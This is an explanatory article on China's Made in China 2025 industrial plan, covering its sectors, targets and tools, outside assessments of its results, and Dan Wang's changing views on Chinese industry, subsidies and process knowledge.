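# Dan Wang on Made in China 2025 and Beijing's Industrial Planning for Technology

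## What Made in China 2025 is, and what Wang has written about it

Made in China 2025 is an industrial plan issued in May 2015 by the State Council, the executive branch of China's central government. It covers ten manufacturing sectors, from chips to farm machinery. Beijing wanted Chinese manufacturers to move into more advanced products and depend less on foreign technology. The plan became widely known abroad in 2018, when the first Trump administration cited it to justify tariffs on Chinese goods. Dan Wang, a technology analyst and writer, followed the plan from China for about six of its ten years and has commented on it in letters, interviews, essays and the book *Breakneck* (2025).

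### Sectors and targets

Premier Li Keqiang first mentioned the programme in his annual report to the legislature in March 2015. Later that month, at a meeting led by Li, the State Council promised special funding and tax incentives for ten sectors, as Zhao (2015) reported in *China unveils ambitious plans to upgrade manufacturing power*. The State Council's full text, *Made in China 2025* (2015), is dated 8 May.

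Made in China 2025 opens with the State Council's reasons for the plan. Chinese manufacturing was the largest in the world, but the State Council called it "large but not strong" because it had few well-known brands and relied heavily on foreign countries for core technologies and high-end equipment. The State Council also described a "two-way squeeze". Rich countries were rebuilding their own industry after the financial crisis, while poorer ones were competing for the work China had depended on, and Chinese labour was getting more expensive. The plan had three steps. China would join the manufacturing powers by 2025, reach the middle of that group by 2035 and reach its front by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

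The ten sectors are:

- information technology, including chips, telecoms equipment and industrial software
- computer-controlled machine tools and robots
- aircraft and space equipment
- offshore engineering equipment and advanced ships
- railway equipment
- energy-saving and new energy vehicles, which include electric cars
- electrical power equipment
- farm machinery
- new materials
- biotech, drugs and advanced medical devices

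Artificial intelligence is not a sector of its own. Neural networks get a passing mention in the paragraph on communications equipment.

The target that alarmed foreign governments, which appears in the plan's box on basic industrial capabilities, was for domestic sources to supply 40 per cent of "core basic components and key basic materials" by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. Many of the plan's other numerical indicators have nothing to do with foreign suppliers. Larger manufacturers, for instance, were to raise their research spending from 0.95 per cent of revenue in 2015 to 1.68 per cent in 2025, and to cut energy use per unit of output by 34 per cent.

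Targets for individual sectors come from a separate technical roadmap, usually called the Green Book, which the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2015) published on its website that October. An advisory committee wrote it with the help of 48 academics and more than 400 industry representatives. *Made in China 2025* (2025), a staff study for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, counts over 250 targets in the roadmap. Chinese firms were to hold 70 per cent of the home market for robots and 80 per cent for high-end machine tools by 2025. The target for electric vehicles was also 80 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026).

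The Chinese government calls the Green Book non-binding, but outside analysts mostly treat it as semi-official because its targets are so specific and Ma Kai, then a vice premier, publicly endorsed it. The targets for chips are the least clear. The State Council's paragraph on integrated circuits contains no number, and the Green Book gives a baseline projection rather than an explicit market-share goal. The US-China Commission's staff read that projection as a target of 50 per cent by 2020. In 2018 the press also reported a 70 per cent target for chips, but the 70 per cent in the plan applies to components and materials across all of manufacturing. Any assessment of the plan's success depends partly on which of these readings it uses.

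### The tools

One of the plan's stated principles is to "let the market lead with government guidance". The Stockholm think tank ISDP (2018) took this fairly seriously. It contrasted the plan with China's earlier, narrower and more state-driven policy for "strategic emerging industries", and judged that Made in China 2025 would eventually need market forces to upgrade industry. Still, the government has many tools for carrying out the plan.

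Grants come from existing budget lines, which the State Council steered towards smart manufacturing, basic components and high-end equipment. It also wanted to shift subsidies gradually from building plants to operating them. It planned to provide tax relief by reforming value-added tax and improving how research expenses are counted. Cheap credit was to come from the state's policy banks, with China Development Bank lending more to manufacturers and the Export-Import Bank supporting those expanding abroad.

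A guidance fund is a state-backed investment fund that buys stakes in companies in favoured industries instead of giving them grants or loans. According to the Congressional Research Service, these funds often also take a board seat, which gives officials some influence over the company. The largest is the national chip fund known as the Big Fund, which has raised more than 683 billion yuan (about $94 billion) since 2014.

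Procurement preferences supply domestic firms with customers. State bodies and state-owned firms buy domestic products even when foreign ones are better. For example, the US-China Commission's staff report that Chinese airlines have bought no foreign regional jets since deliveries of the Chinese C909 began in 2015, although the C909 burns more fuel and has a shorter range than comparable models. Because nobody wants to buy the first unit of a new machine, the State Council also promised incentives for buyers of "first sets" of major equipment, and compensation for the risk of using untried components and materials.

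In practice officials combined these tools. Electric-car makers first received grants and cheap land, electricity and loans. Support later shifted to buyers, who got rebates, tax exemptions and faster registration. For years a car qualified for subsidies only if its battery was made in China, which also protected battery makers from foreign competition. Foreign firms also faced measures outside the published plan: pressure to form joint ventures with Chinese partners, demands for technology in exchange for market access, and rules that tightened once a domestic product was good enough to replace theirs.

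RAND researchers found that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen from their peaks around 2022, as local budgets tightened. They also found that the state now relies more on mandates and less on spending.

### From a central target to a local project

The State Council sent its notice to every provincial government and ministry and told them to implement it "meticulously". It created a leading group, headed by State Council leaders, and gave the daily work to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Every region had to write its own implementation plan "based on local conditions" and work out the detailed measures. A city therefore received a target for robots as a general instruction, and its officials had to find the site, the money and the companies.

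Wang's annual letter for 2020 helps to explain why Beijing governs this way. He had spent the year reading every issue of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, and concluded that many party slogans are "deliberately vague" so that lower-level officials can figure out how to carry them out. He reasoned that the leadership has to address all local officials and the whole population at once, and that the more complex a system is, the simpler its rules must be. He also pointed to the party's power to select personnel, and quoted the economist Barry Naughton on the unusually strong incentives for local bureaucrats to encourage growth. A mayor under this system has good reason to turn a national priority into a visible local project, and considerable freedom to choose the project.

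But Wang was writing about party slogans in general, and his example that year was "dual circulation", a phrase about the balance of domestic and foreign demand. Made in China 2025 only partly fits the description. In an interview with The Wire China, a news magazine, he called the plan's self-sufficiency targets "extraordinarily precise". Beijing specified the market share it wanted but left much of the method to others.

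Dongguan, a city of eight million in the Pearl River Delta, is an example of this. The New York Times' *Why Made in China 2025 Will Succeed, Despite Trump* describes a Dongguan Mentech Optical & Magnetic factory there, where each new machine does work that once took 15 people 26 steps. Wages were rising, and young people had lost interest in factory jobs. The city supports several research centres that help local factories automate, including the Guangdong Intelligent Robotics Institute. Its director, Zhang Guojun, told the newspaper that Dongguan had been automating well before 2015, "but the policy provided us a clear direction". If he is right, Beijing encouraged what firms and officials were already doing for their own reasons, so it is hard to say how much of Dongguan's automation resulted from the plan.

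Local discretion could also work against a target. Machine tools and robots share a heading in the plan, but local governments came to favour robots. The US-China Commission's staff write that subsidies for machine-tool makers began to dwindle and some of those firms went bankrupt.

### One plan among many

Made in China 2025 is one of a long series of state plans. In the Wire China interview, Wang traced the series back to the first five-year plan of 1953 and included the 863 Program, a technology plan of 1986. State plans for chips alone go back to the 1950s, according to *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019), and the current effort dates from 2014. Beijing issued national guidelines for the chip industry that year and set up the Big Fund to provide chipmakers with capital, a year before Made in China 2025 appeared.

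Made in China 2025 was also a means of carrying out the national science and technology plan for 2006 to 2020. In November 2016 the State Council published its *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries*, which set numerical goals for many of the same technologies and assigned ministries to each. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues the work in sectors where China still has gaps, such as aerospace, machine tools and semiconductors. A Chinese company's success in one of these fields can therefore be credited to several plans.

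### Washington's target, and the end of the name

Americans objected to Beijing's methods as much as its goals. US officials and many foreign companies had complained for years about stolen intellectual property, coerced technology transfer and a protected home market, and The China Project's *Made in China 2025* traces their hostility to the plan to those grievances. State-funded purchases of foreign technology firms added to the worry. In the plan, Beijing announced that it meant to replace foreign suppliers and set percentages and dates for doing so.

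In 2018 the Trump administration invoked Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair trade practices, and put tariffs on most Chinese imports. The Wire China (2025) counted 116 mentions of Made in China 2025 in the case that Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative, made for the tariffs. The economist Shang-Jin Wei noted in *China's innovation strategy* (2018) that Trump singled out the plan when he announced a second round of tariffs.

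Beijing responded by talking about the plan less. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested during the dispute that American pressure was part of the reason China had toned down its rhetoric. Reports emerged in December 2018 that Beijing might delay some targets or replace the programme altogether. In a Bloomberg column that appeared in the Macau Daily Times as *China's made in 2025 ambitions are a paper tiger* (2018), Anjani Trivedi pointed out that on the day of those reports the State Council decided to upgrade farm machinery and the industry ministry promised new policies for advanced manufacturing, both of which were aims of the plan.

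Wang told The Wire China that Chinese officials were also deflecting criticism by attributing the precise targets to the enthusiasm of "a few academics and bureaucrats" and saying that the targets were not exactly binding. But the advisory committee kept revising its roadmap, with new editions in 2017, 2019 and 2023. The 2015 edition has "Made in China 2025" in its title, while the 2023 title refers only to "China's Manufacturing Industry". This is fairly good evidence that Beijing continued the programme after dropping the name.

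### Wang's writings on the plan

Wang grew up in Canada, studied philosophy and worked in Silicon Valley before he moved to Asia. According to the Hoover Institution's *Dan Wang* profile, he was the technology analyst at Gavekal Dragonomics from 2017 to 2023, based in Hong Kong, Beijing and then Shanghai. He then went to Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, and is now a research fellow at Hoover, part of Stanford University. Gavekal Dragonomics sells research on the Chinese economy, and Gavekal says his job included regular contact with policymakers and corporate executives. His evidence comes largely from those conversations and from living in China.

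Wang's most direct work on the plan is also his least accessible. *2018 letter* (Wang, 2018) lists "a general evaluation of the prospects of success of 2025" among the reports he wrote for work that year, and says that only fragments of the year's work are public. It points readers to an episode of the Bloomberg podcast *Odd Lots* and to his remarks on the plan in the New York Times, on chips in the Financial Times and on electric vehicles in the Wall Street Journal. The letter gives no verdict on the plan and discusses Mozart and Verdi at much greater length than industrial policy. His remarks to reporters are too short to show how he weighed the evidence, so his reasoning in 2018 is harder to check than his later views.

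Those later views come from several kinds of sources. In the Wire China interview, from about the start of 2021, Wang said that the plan's targets deserve to be taken "seriously but not literally", which is his clearest statement on the plan as a whole. His 2020 letter describes how the party steers local officials. The idea of process knowledge, meaning production skill that people gain by practice and can hardly write down, goes back to *How Technology Grows*, a 2018 essay on his website. Wang (2020), an article for the magazine *Japan SPOTLIGHT*, covers the exposure of Chinese companies to American suppliers. *Breakneck* came out in August 2025, and Wang describes it on his website as seven annual letters, six on China and one on the United States.

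Wang wrote the 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay "The Real China Model" with Arthur Kroeber. It is the source of the argument about deep infrastructure, their term for the transport, data and power networks and the skilled workforce that many industries draw on. In *China's Economic Transformation*, Kroeber (2018) identified himself as founding partner and head of research at Gavekal Dragonomics, where Wang was then an analyst. The essay presents the shared view of two long-time colleagues, so it is safer to credit both men with any argument that goes beyond what Wang has written alone.

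## Whether the plan worked: Wang's judgements from 2018 to 2026

In his annual letters Wang mostly judges Chinese technology as a whole, and Made in China 2025 only by implication. In 2019 he compared China's technological success to a paper tiger, but he also forecast that Chinese firms would catch up. So he had changed his mind less than it seems by 2025, when he thought success had become normal in Chinese industry.

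### 2018 to 2020: weak foundations, good prospects

Bloomberg (2018) interviewed Wang about the plan that May for the *Odd Lots* podcast. According to Bloomberg's summary, the episode covers where the programme was succeeding and where it was struggling, which suggests that Wang already saw a mixed record.

In his much fuller 2019 letter, Wang wrote that there was "not yet much terribly impressive about China's technology achievements". He gave Chinese firms credit for solar power, mobile-network equipment and high-speed rail, and saw good progress in smartphones and drones. But he called the foundations "fragile", because so many Chinese products depended on American components, and US export restrictions had just shown how badly a company could suffer without them. He found Chinese firms weak in cars, chips and aircraft, even in their home market.

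Wang also rejected much of the evidence that others cited for Chinese strength. He regarded patents, research spending and journal articles as inputs, which are "irrelevant if they don't deliver output". He didn't think a lively consumer internet made a country a technological leader either. He wanted to see commercial results, and suspected that Chinese firms were "underperformers as a whole". As a rough test, he noted that it was harder to name global Chinese brands than Japanese or Korean ones, even from when those countries were about as rich per person as China was in 2019. He preferred to judge China by chips, machine tools and commercial aircraft, which have clear technical and commercial benchmarks, and Chinese firms had a poor record in all three.

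Wang's forecast was much more favourable than these observations. He expected Chinese firms to reach the technological frontier in the long run and then push it forward, though he gave no date. Chinese workers made most of the world's goods and so gained the most process knowledge, he argued, and the home market was huge. US sanctions had given companies and officials a further reason to try. He also expected Chinese workers to copy the foreign equipment they used and to make final products that were just as good.

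Wang admitted that this case was "theoretical and a priori", and listed what could go wrong. Workers might not understand their tools well enough to reproduce or improve them. Policy distortions limited competition in the home market, and productivity growth had been slowing for a decade. Chinese labour was still so cheap that companies had little reason to invest in the best robots and software.

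Wang was slightly more confident in his 2020 letter than he had been a year earlier. He conceded that heavy state involvement was a drag and that China "might well repeat the industrial policy mistakes" of the past. But he thought complete failure unlikely, because Chinese engineers only had to reinvent things that already existed. He also wrote that Chinese companies were building globally competitive brands, which he had found lacking in 2019. He still would not promise quick success.

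### 2023 to the start of 2026

Wang's *2023 letter* is gloomier about the economy. The recovery expected after zero-Covid ended had not come, and the main stock index had fallen 17 per cent since the start of the year. He thought Xi Jinping was right about 60 per cent of the problems he saw but reliably made them worse with "brute force solutions". Wang wasn't optimistic about growth, but he thought people were forgetting that China still had many strengths.

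Wang's most favourable verdict came in August 2025, when he and Kroeber wrote in "The Real China Model" that China "has been wildly successful" in pursuing the aims of Made in China 2025. They noted that Chinese factories built almost three-quarters of the world's electric vehicles in 2024, and that China accounted for 40 per cent of world electric vehicle exports. Chinese companies also made most of the world's batteries and controlled the solar supply chain. Wang and Kroeber described China as dominant in drones and industrial automation as well.

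Wang and Kroeber acknowledged waste, corruption and very thin profits, and wrote that the current model "virtually guarantees slower economic growth". They thought these problems were too small to stop China's technological progress, and that Chinese officials accepted them because Beijing cared more about self-sufficiency and technology than about fast growth. So "wildly successful" is a judgement about industry, and doesn't address whether that success has made ordinary Chinese people better off.

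*Breakneck* came out the same month. Wang later wrote that he had made clear in the book that he wanted a broader kind of human flourishing than the Communist Party could deliver.

*2025 letter*, which was online by 1 January 2026, contains Wang's broadest claim, that Chinese technological success is "now the rule rather than the exception". He made exceptions for chips and aviation and thought China led "almost everywhere else". He wrote that a Chinese carmaker takes about 18 months to get a new design on the road, while American, German and Japanese companies take about five years. He expected Chinese firms to overtake more of their Western competitors over the next decade, but wrote that this would not make China "a broad success", because young people were struggling to find work and the party was tightening its control over business and society.

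Wang gave three reasons why Americans underrate Chinese industry. First, many Western elites hope that an ageing population, debt or a political collapse will stop China's progress. Wang replied that advanced industries don't need many millions of workers, and pointed to South Korea, whose electronics industry does well even as its population shrinks. Second, members of Congress tend to explain Chinese success by subsidies and theft. Wang called these complaints legitimate but thought they left out China's deep infrastructure and the fierce competition between Chinese firms. Third, Westerners accept that China can do "scaling" but treat it as separate from "innovation", which they think the West does. Wang rejected the distinction because factory workers keep finding technical improvements as they make things.

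### The outside scorecards

Several groups of researchers have reviewed the plan, and they did not all measure the same thing.

*Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025) uses the most elaborate method. The US Chamber of Commerce commissioned the study from the research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium tested whether China had come to depend less on imports and on foreign companies, compete better worldwide and lead in technology. It chose at least two or three representative products for each sub-sector it covered, then combined trade figures, market shares, company revenues and international patents with interviews and a survey of Chamber members. Those members compete with the Chinese firms under review, so their answers should be treated with some caution.

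Boullenois and colleagues found that China had largely succeeded in reducing its dependence on imports. Newer Chinese firms had taken market share from foreign ones in every targeted sector. But in most sectors Chinese companies still trailed foreign ones in global revenue, market share and the most advanced technology. Sixty-two per cent of the foreign firms surveyed expected their Chinese competitors to catch up within five to ten years.

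The US-China Commission's staff checked results against the sector targets in the 2015 Green Book. They looked at global market share, local sourcing and the development of particular technologies, and concluded that China had broadly met its targets in half of the sectors. They also reported that China's share of world manufacturing value added rose from 25.9 to 28.8 per cent between 2015 and 2023. In 2023 China exported $1.5 trillion of goods in the plan's sectors, just under a fifth of the world total.

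Andreas Mischer (2025), in a commentary for MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, asked how competitive Chinese technology was and how far it still relied on foreign suppliers. He found strong results in three sectors, moderate in five and limited in two, but gave no formula for his grades. The Office of Senator Rubio's *The World China Made* (2024) applied the simpler test of whether China could credibly claim to lead the world.

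| Sector | US-China Commission staff: targets | MERICS: competitiveness and reliance on foreign suppliers | Rubio's office: world leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Broadly met | Strong | Leader |
| Electrical equipment | Broadly met | Strong | Leader |
| Rail | Fell short | Strong | Leader |
| Ships | Broadly met | Moderate | Leader |
| Biotech and medical devices | Broadly met | Moderate | Progress |
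| Information technology | Fell short on chips | Moderate | Progress on chips |
| New materials | Fell short | Moderate | Progress |
| Farm machinery | Fell short | Moderate | Fell short |
| Machine tools and robots | Fell short | Limited | Progress |
| Aircraft and space | Met for space, fell short for aircraft | Limited | Progress |

All three agree on electric vehicles and electrical equipment. They disagree most about rail. The Commission's staff marked it down because China missed its export targets, although they too call China a global leader in the industry. Ships are also hard to grade. China took 70 per cent of new commercial shipbuilding orders in 2024, according to Mischer, but missed its 2020 target for making the equipment inside high-tech ships. The Commission's staff list ships among the successes but, in an appendix, describe progress on specialised ships such as gas tankers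 as "mixed".

Even reviewers who use much the same targets can get very different totals. Boullenois and colleagues cite the *South China Morning Post*, which found in 2024 that China had met over 86 per cent of some 260 targets. The Commission's staff used a similar list and put the share at half. The newspaper counted individual targets, so a sector could score well while missing its most important ones.

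### How the yardstick changes the answer

Machine tools are the clearest example. Since 2021, China has exported more computer-controlled machines than it has imported, so it has succeeded as measured by the trade balance. But many of those exports come from foreign companies that moved production to China. Chinese firms hold only about a third of their home market, against a target of 80 per cent, and foreign firms control 90 per cent of the Chinese market for high-end ball screws, a key component.

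The Chinese government has not settled which kind of self-sufficiency it wants. Boullenois and colleagues found that the Green Book variously measures self-sufficiency by goods made in China, goods that Chinese firms design and make, and the share of parts under Chinese control. One executive told them that companies had been "quietly told" that foreign firms' production in China could count. Others said this tends to change once local companies can compete.

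Quality matters as well as ownership. Mischer found that Chinese firms held 95 per cent of China's farm machinery market in 2025, but most of the high-end equipment still came from abroad. The plan therefore looks more successful when all tractors are counted than when only the most advanced ones are.

Chinese industry looks much worse when measured by profits than by market share. Mischer reports that at least 20 per cent of Chinese industrial companies are losing money, a level last seen in the early 2000s. Profits at Chinese makers of computer-controlled machine tools fell by 76.6 per cent in 2024, according to the Commission's staff. Wang distrusts this kind of measure. In the 2025 letter he compared the phone maker Xiaomi, which announced in 2021 that it would make electric cars and was shipping them within four years, with Apple, which spent ten years and $10 billion on a car before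 giving up. Xiaomi was worth $130 billion at the time, about half as much as the mobile advertising company AppLovin, and Wang thought this reflected badly on financial valuations rather than on Xiaomi. The comparison is good evidence of what a strong Chinese firm can do, but Xiaomi is unusually successful and reveals little about the fifth of industrial firms that are losing money.

The plan looks weakest when judged by economic growth. Boullenois and colleagues found that total factor productivity, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used, has stagnated over the past decade. Wang and Kroeber can answer that growth isn't Beijing's main goal. But Mischer argues that the plan was originally meant to keep China's growth from stalling before the country became rich, and that self-reliance became the main goal only after the US restrictions of 2018. If he is right, "wildly successful"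 describes the plan better when it is judged by Beijing's current goals than by its goals in 2015.

### Did Wang change his mind?

Wang presents his forecast as having come true. In the 2025 letter he quotes his 2019 prediction that Chinese workers would "replicate the tooling and make just as good final products", and says this is now close to the consensus, but he doesn't quote the remark about the paper tiger. He also recalls that when he moved to China in 2017 it was already clear to him that Chinese firms were improving and taking global market share, which is a much more favourable assessment than the one he gave in 2019.

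Wang was largely right about where China was heading in final products, though he hadn't picked out the industry where it would do best. Cars were on his list of weak industries in 2019, but by the first half of 2024 domestic makers had 90 per cent of the Chinese market for new energy vehicles. He was also right to forecast technological progress despite his worries about the economy, as Chinese firms advanced even though productivity stayed weak. His worry about cheap labour was misplaced, since he now reports that China regularly installs as many robots as the rest of the world combined.

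The tooling half of the prediction has held up less well. Three foreign companies, Fanuc, Mitsubishi and Siemens, hold 69 per cent of the Chinese market for computer-controlled machine tools, although Chinese firms have probably at least doubled their share of the high-end segment since 2018. In 2019 Wang named chips, machine tools and commercial aviation as the hard cases. By 2025 he had dropped machine tools from the list, a change that none of the reviewers does much to support. "Dominant" is also too strong for industrial automation. China uses more robots than any other country, but Chinese firms supply only about half of its robot market, against a target of 70 per cent.

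Wang changed his mind about how to measure success. In 2019 he compared the $5 trillion market value of the five largest American technology companies with the $1 trillion of Alibaba and Tencent, and said that five to one felt "intuitively right" as a measure of relative capabilities. By 2025 he was arguing that market value can be a very poor measure of industrial strength. Some of the difference between his 2019 and 2025 verdicts comes from this change of measure, and the rest from real progress by Chinese firms. The 2019 forecast also had no deadline, so slow progress could hardly have refuted it.

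### How much the plan caused

A sector can succeed largely for reasons other than the plan. China was already the largest shipbuilding country by 2015, after its shipyards had received about $91 billion in subsidies between 2006 and 2013 alone. The Commission's staff judge that ships and electrical equipment were on course for dominance before the plan began. Boullenois and colleagues left high-speed rail out of most of their analysis because China had basically achieved its aims there by 2015. Rubio's office calls China the world leader in four sectors, these three and electric vehicles, so electric vehicles are the best candidate for a success that the plan helped to produce.

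Meeting a target is also weak evidence that the plan worked. The Green Book generally based its targets on forecasts of where markets and technology were heading. In industries where China was already strong, the targets mostly followed the existing trend, so China could meet many of them by carrying on as before.

A better test would compare how the firms favoured by the plan performed with how they would have performed without it. Among the studies that Boullenois and colleagues summarise, a 2024 firm-level paper published by the economics network CEPR comes closest to this. It found that the plan had directed subsidies into research at targeted firms, but that their productivity and profits had not risen substantially. This counts against the plan, though a study of individual firms can miss benefits that spread to their suppliers and competitors.

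There is better evidence that the plan changed what the government did. Guidance fund investment increased more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020. Companies told Boullenois and colleagues that 2015 was a turning point in many sectors, when discrimination against foreign firms grew and local, informal practices became national policy. Support on that scale probably affected the results, but nobody has shown how much.

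Wang's own explanation makes the plan look less important than "wildly successful" suggests. In 2019 he based his forecast mainly on factory experience and the size of the home market, both of which China had before 2015. In 2025 he and Kroeber wrote that industrial policy worked "not simply because planners picked the right sectors and subsidized them", and largely credited deep infrastructure. If they are right, Chinese firms would probably have made a good part of this progress under a less ambitious plan.

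## Subsidies, local governments and factory skills: what drove the results and what they cost

Wang and Kroeber argue that deep infrastructure mattered more than subsidies, but the US-China Commission and the Rhodium Group put more weight on state money and protection from foreign competitors. Some of Wang's critics say he overlooks the workers harmed by China's rise.

### State money and protection

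Wang and Kroeber put state support at 1 to 2 per cent of GDP a year, counting subsidies, cheap credit and tax breaks. China's GDP was nearly $19 trillion in 2024, so that share would be roughly $190 billion to $375 billion a year.

Their range agrees with the main estimate in the US-China Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels*. That estimate, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is that China spent at least 1.73 per cent of GDP, or about $250 billion, on industrial policy in 2019. This included $54 billion in direct subsidies, $65 billion in tax incentives and $74 billion in below-market credit. The same method gave 0.3 to 0.7 per cent for seven other large economies, including the United States. A 2025 IMF working paper puts the figure for China much higher, at 4.4 per cent of GDP in 2023, or about $800 billion. The IMF economists assumed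 that unlisted firms get subsidies at the same rate as listed ones, which tend to be larger or state-owned, and warned that this might overstate the total. Wang and Kroeber's figure is therefore at the cautious end of these estimates.

The Commission argues that the money worked together with protection. Chinese firms could grow large at home before they faced foreign competition, and they learned from their foreign partners. Leading foreign train makers, for example, formed joint ventures with Chinese companies to get a share of China's rail expansion, and helped create their strongest competitor. In the car industry, one study found that a joint venture with a foreign company improved the quality of the cars the Chinese partner made on its own, by as much as 12.7 per cent between 2007 and 2014.

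Some of the state's help doesn't appear in any list of subsidies. In *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, a second Rhodium study for the US Chamber of Commerce, Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026) argue that the whole financial system favours industry over households. Banks lend cheaply to companies because they expect the state to back the loans, and public money goes to industrial infrastructure more than to public services. The IMF estimated in February 2026 that the renminbi was about 16 per cent undervalued, which also helps industry by making Chinese exports cheaper abroad. If Boullenois and colleagues are right, the figure of 1 to 2 per cent of GDP understates the state's help. It also becomes harder to separate subsidies from deep infrastructure, because the same bias towards industry helped to pay for the infrastructure.

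Still, subsidies don't reliably produce good companies. The Commission cites a study of listed Chinese firms that found subsidies tended to go to the less productive ones. According to a recent commentary for the Lowy Institute, subsidies help the carmaker BYD, the battery maker CATL and the telecoms company Huawei, but are not necessarily what puts them ahead; their scale, China's large technical workforce and its hold on supply chains also help. But BYD was among the largest recipients of direct government grants in 2024, so it is hard to separate the effect of its skill from that of government support.

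### Deep infrastructure and process knowledge

Wang and Kroeber support their case for deep infrastructure by citing the scale of what China has built. Its expressway network is twice as long as the American interstate system. Every year China adds as much power generation as the United Kingdom has in total, and electricity now supplies nearly 30 per cent of the energy China uses, compared with 22 per cent in the United States. They argue that this abundant power allowed high-speed rail and electric vehicles to grow quickly.

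They also write that China had no master plan for electrification. Officials were dealing with separate problems, such as power shortages in industrial zones and coal trains taking up too much railway capacity. So the state built the grid, but largely not because of Made in China 2025.

The workforce is the hardest part of deep infrastructure to measure. China has more than 70 million industrial workers, and many of its managers, engineers and workers have decades of process knowledge. In his 2019 letter, Wang distinguished three forms of technology: tools, written instructions such as blueprints, and process knowledge. He illustrated the last with a cook who has good equipment and an extremely detailed recipe but will struggle to make a great dish without cooking experience. Similarly, a company with the best machines and designs can still make poor products until its workers have had enough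 practice. People also lose process knowledge when they stop using it. Wang's example is Fogbank, a secret material used in hydrogen bombs. After the experts retired, the US government no longer knew how to make it and had to spend millions of dollars to recover the knowledge.

Wang's main evidence comes from smartphones. He wrote that Apple had trained a million workers a year in Shenzhen and other Chinese cities over the previous decade. Even if most learned little, a few thousand engineers on the production lines became the world's best at assembling electronics. According to an academic estimate that Wang cites, China's share of the value added in each phone rose from 4 to 25 per cent over about ten years, as Chinese firms learned to make the more valuable components. Chinese phone brands used the same suppliers, and by 2019 they had about 40 per cent of world sales, though they earned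 little profit.

The smartphone figures show that Chinese firms moved into harder work, but not why. One explanation is that they learned through practice. The Commission's explanation is that Chinese officials gave foreign companies incentives to build up local suppliers, which then sold to the foreign companies' Chinese competitors. Wang gives a clearer example in *Breakneck*. According to *The Engineering State*, a review of the book in American Affairs, he describes an industrial park in Zheng'an that makes one in seven of the world's guitars. Guitars were never among the plan's ten sectors, so Chinese manufacturers can evidently build a strong cluster without being one of Beijing's priorities. But the reviewer also found too little hard data in the book and too little on how China favoured investment over consumption, which Rhodium stresses.

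Wang and Kroeber also compare Xiaomi's car with Apple's abandoned one, as Wang did again in his 2025 letter. Apple had $40 billion in cash when it first considered making a car, while Xiaomi was worth only $80 billion when its founder, Lei Jun, promised to invest $10 billion in electric vehicles. In June 2025 a Xiaomi set the lap record for electric cars at the Nürburgring, a difficult German racetrack. Wang and Kroeber argue that Xiaomi succeeded because Lei could draw on experienced workers, battery partners and an existing electronics industry, while Apple had nothing comparable in the United States.

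But Apple had its phones made in China for years, so it could presumably have used many of the same suppliers for a car. Xiaomi also benefited from foreign investment. Tesla worked with a Chinese company, LK Group, on a giant press that casts a car frame in one piece, and the Commission says LK reportedly shared the technology with Xiaomi and others. Wang could describe this as process knowledge spreading through a supplier, but the Commission counts it as technology transfer.

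The Commission calls China's shared suppliers and skills an "industrial commons", which is close to what Wang and Kroeber mean by deep infrastructure. The Commission and the two writers disagree mainly about where it came from. The Commission thinks industrial policy built it, while Wang and Kroeber give more credit to general infrastructure and long manufacturing experience.

Comparing sectors helps a little in explaining the results. Makers of electric cars and machine tools use the same grid and ports and can hire from the same workforce, so deep infrastructure alone can't explain why the carmakers did so much better. Subsidies explain the difference well, since local governments backed electric cars heavily and let support for machine tools dwindle. But China has also spent over $100 billion on chips since 2014 and is still behind, so subsidies are a poor explanation for the results in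 that industry. Subsidies probably worked best where Chinese firms already had related skills. BYD, for instance, made batteries for mobile phones before it made cars.

### The workers' side

In *The Dark Side of China's Success*, a letter to *Foreign Affairs*, Wu Jieh-min (2026), a sociologist at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, accepted Wang and Kroeber's description of China's industrial capacity but objected that they had ignored the political system behind it. Wu wrote that process knowledge "wasn't free" and that China's development depended on an authoritarian state, "unequal citizenship for migrants" and the extraction of surplus value, which is the value workers produce beyond what they are paid.

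Many factory workers on the coast are migrants from inland provinces. Restrictions on where they can settle and a weak safety net leave them with less security than established residents of the cities where they work. Wu also argued that the United States could not copy China's results without holding down consumption, subsidising business on a huge scale and letting the state direct capital.

*Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of 'Building'*, a January 2026 essay in the *Made in China Journal*, makes a similar criticism of *Breakneck*. It acknowledges that Wang describes the coercion of the one-child policy and the zero-Covid lockdowns at length, but objects that he treats such coercion as exceptional, when local governments routinely use state power to assemble land quickly and limit disputes over compensation. The essay warns that praise for China's building can obscure "whose labour made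 the miracle possible".

The labour and subsidy explanations overlap in solar power, where companies got cheaper labour and tax incentives from the same scheme. The Commission reports that solar companies received the incentives for taking part in transfers of Uyghur forced labour, and it lists worker repression and forced labour among the tools of Chinese industrial policy.

Wang and Kroeber credit the sophistication, scale and speed of Chinese workers, not low wages, for keeping electronics assembly in China. This reasonably answers anyone who thinks Chinese labour is merely cheap, but it doesn't answer Wu, because skilled workers can be badly treated too. Wu is more convincing about who suffered for China's success than about what caused it. The letter contains no estimate of how much firms saved, and unequal treatment of migrants can't easily explain why China leads in electric cars but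 not in aircraft.

### How rival cities start a price war

Wang says little about competition between local governments. He comes closest in his 2020 letter, where he quotes Naughton on local officials' growth incentives. But he uses the quotation to explain why China is unlikely to become complacent, and does not connect the incentives with duplicate factories. In their essay, Wang and Kroeber blame lavish funding for the dozens of companies making similar products, but do not explain why so many cities supported them. The Commission and Rhodium give a fuller account.

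Provincial and local governments issue over 80 per cent of China's industrial policies, according to research that the Commission cites. When Beijing made electric vehicles a priority in the early 2010s, dozens of cities tried to become the national centre of the industry. On top of the usual grants and cheap land, they offered companies procurement contracts and specially designed industrial parks. This made sense for each city because a successful carmaker would bring it jobs and growth, while the damage from having too many carmakers would be spread across the country.

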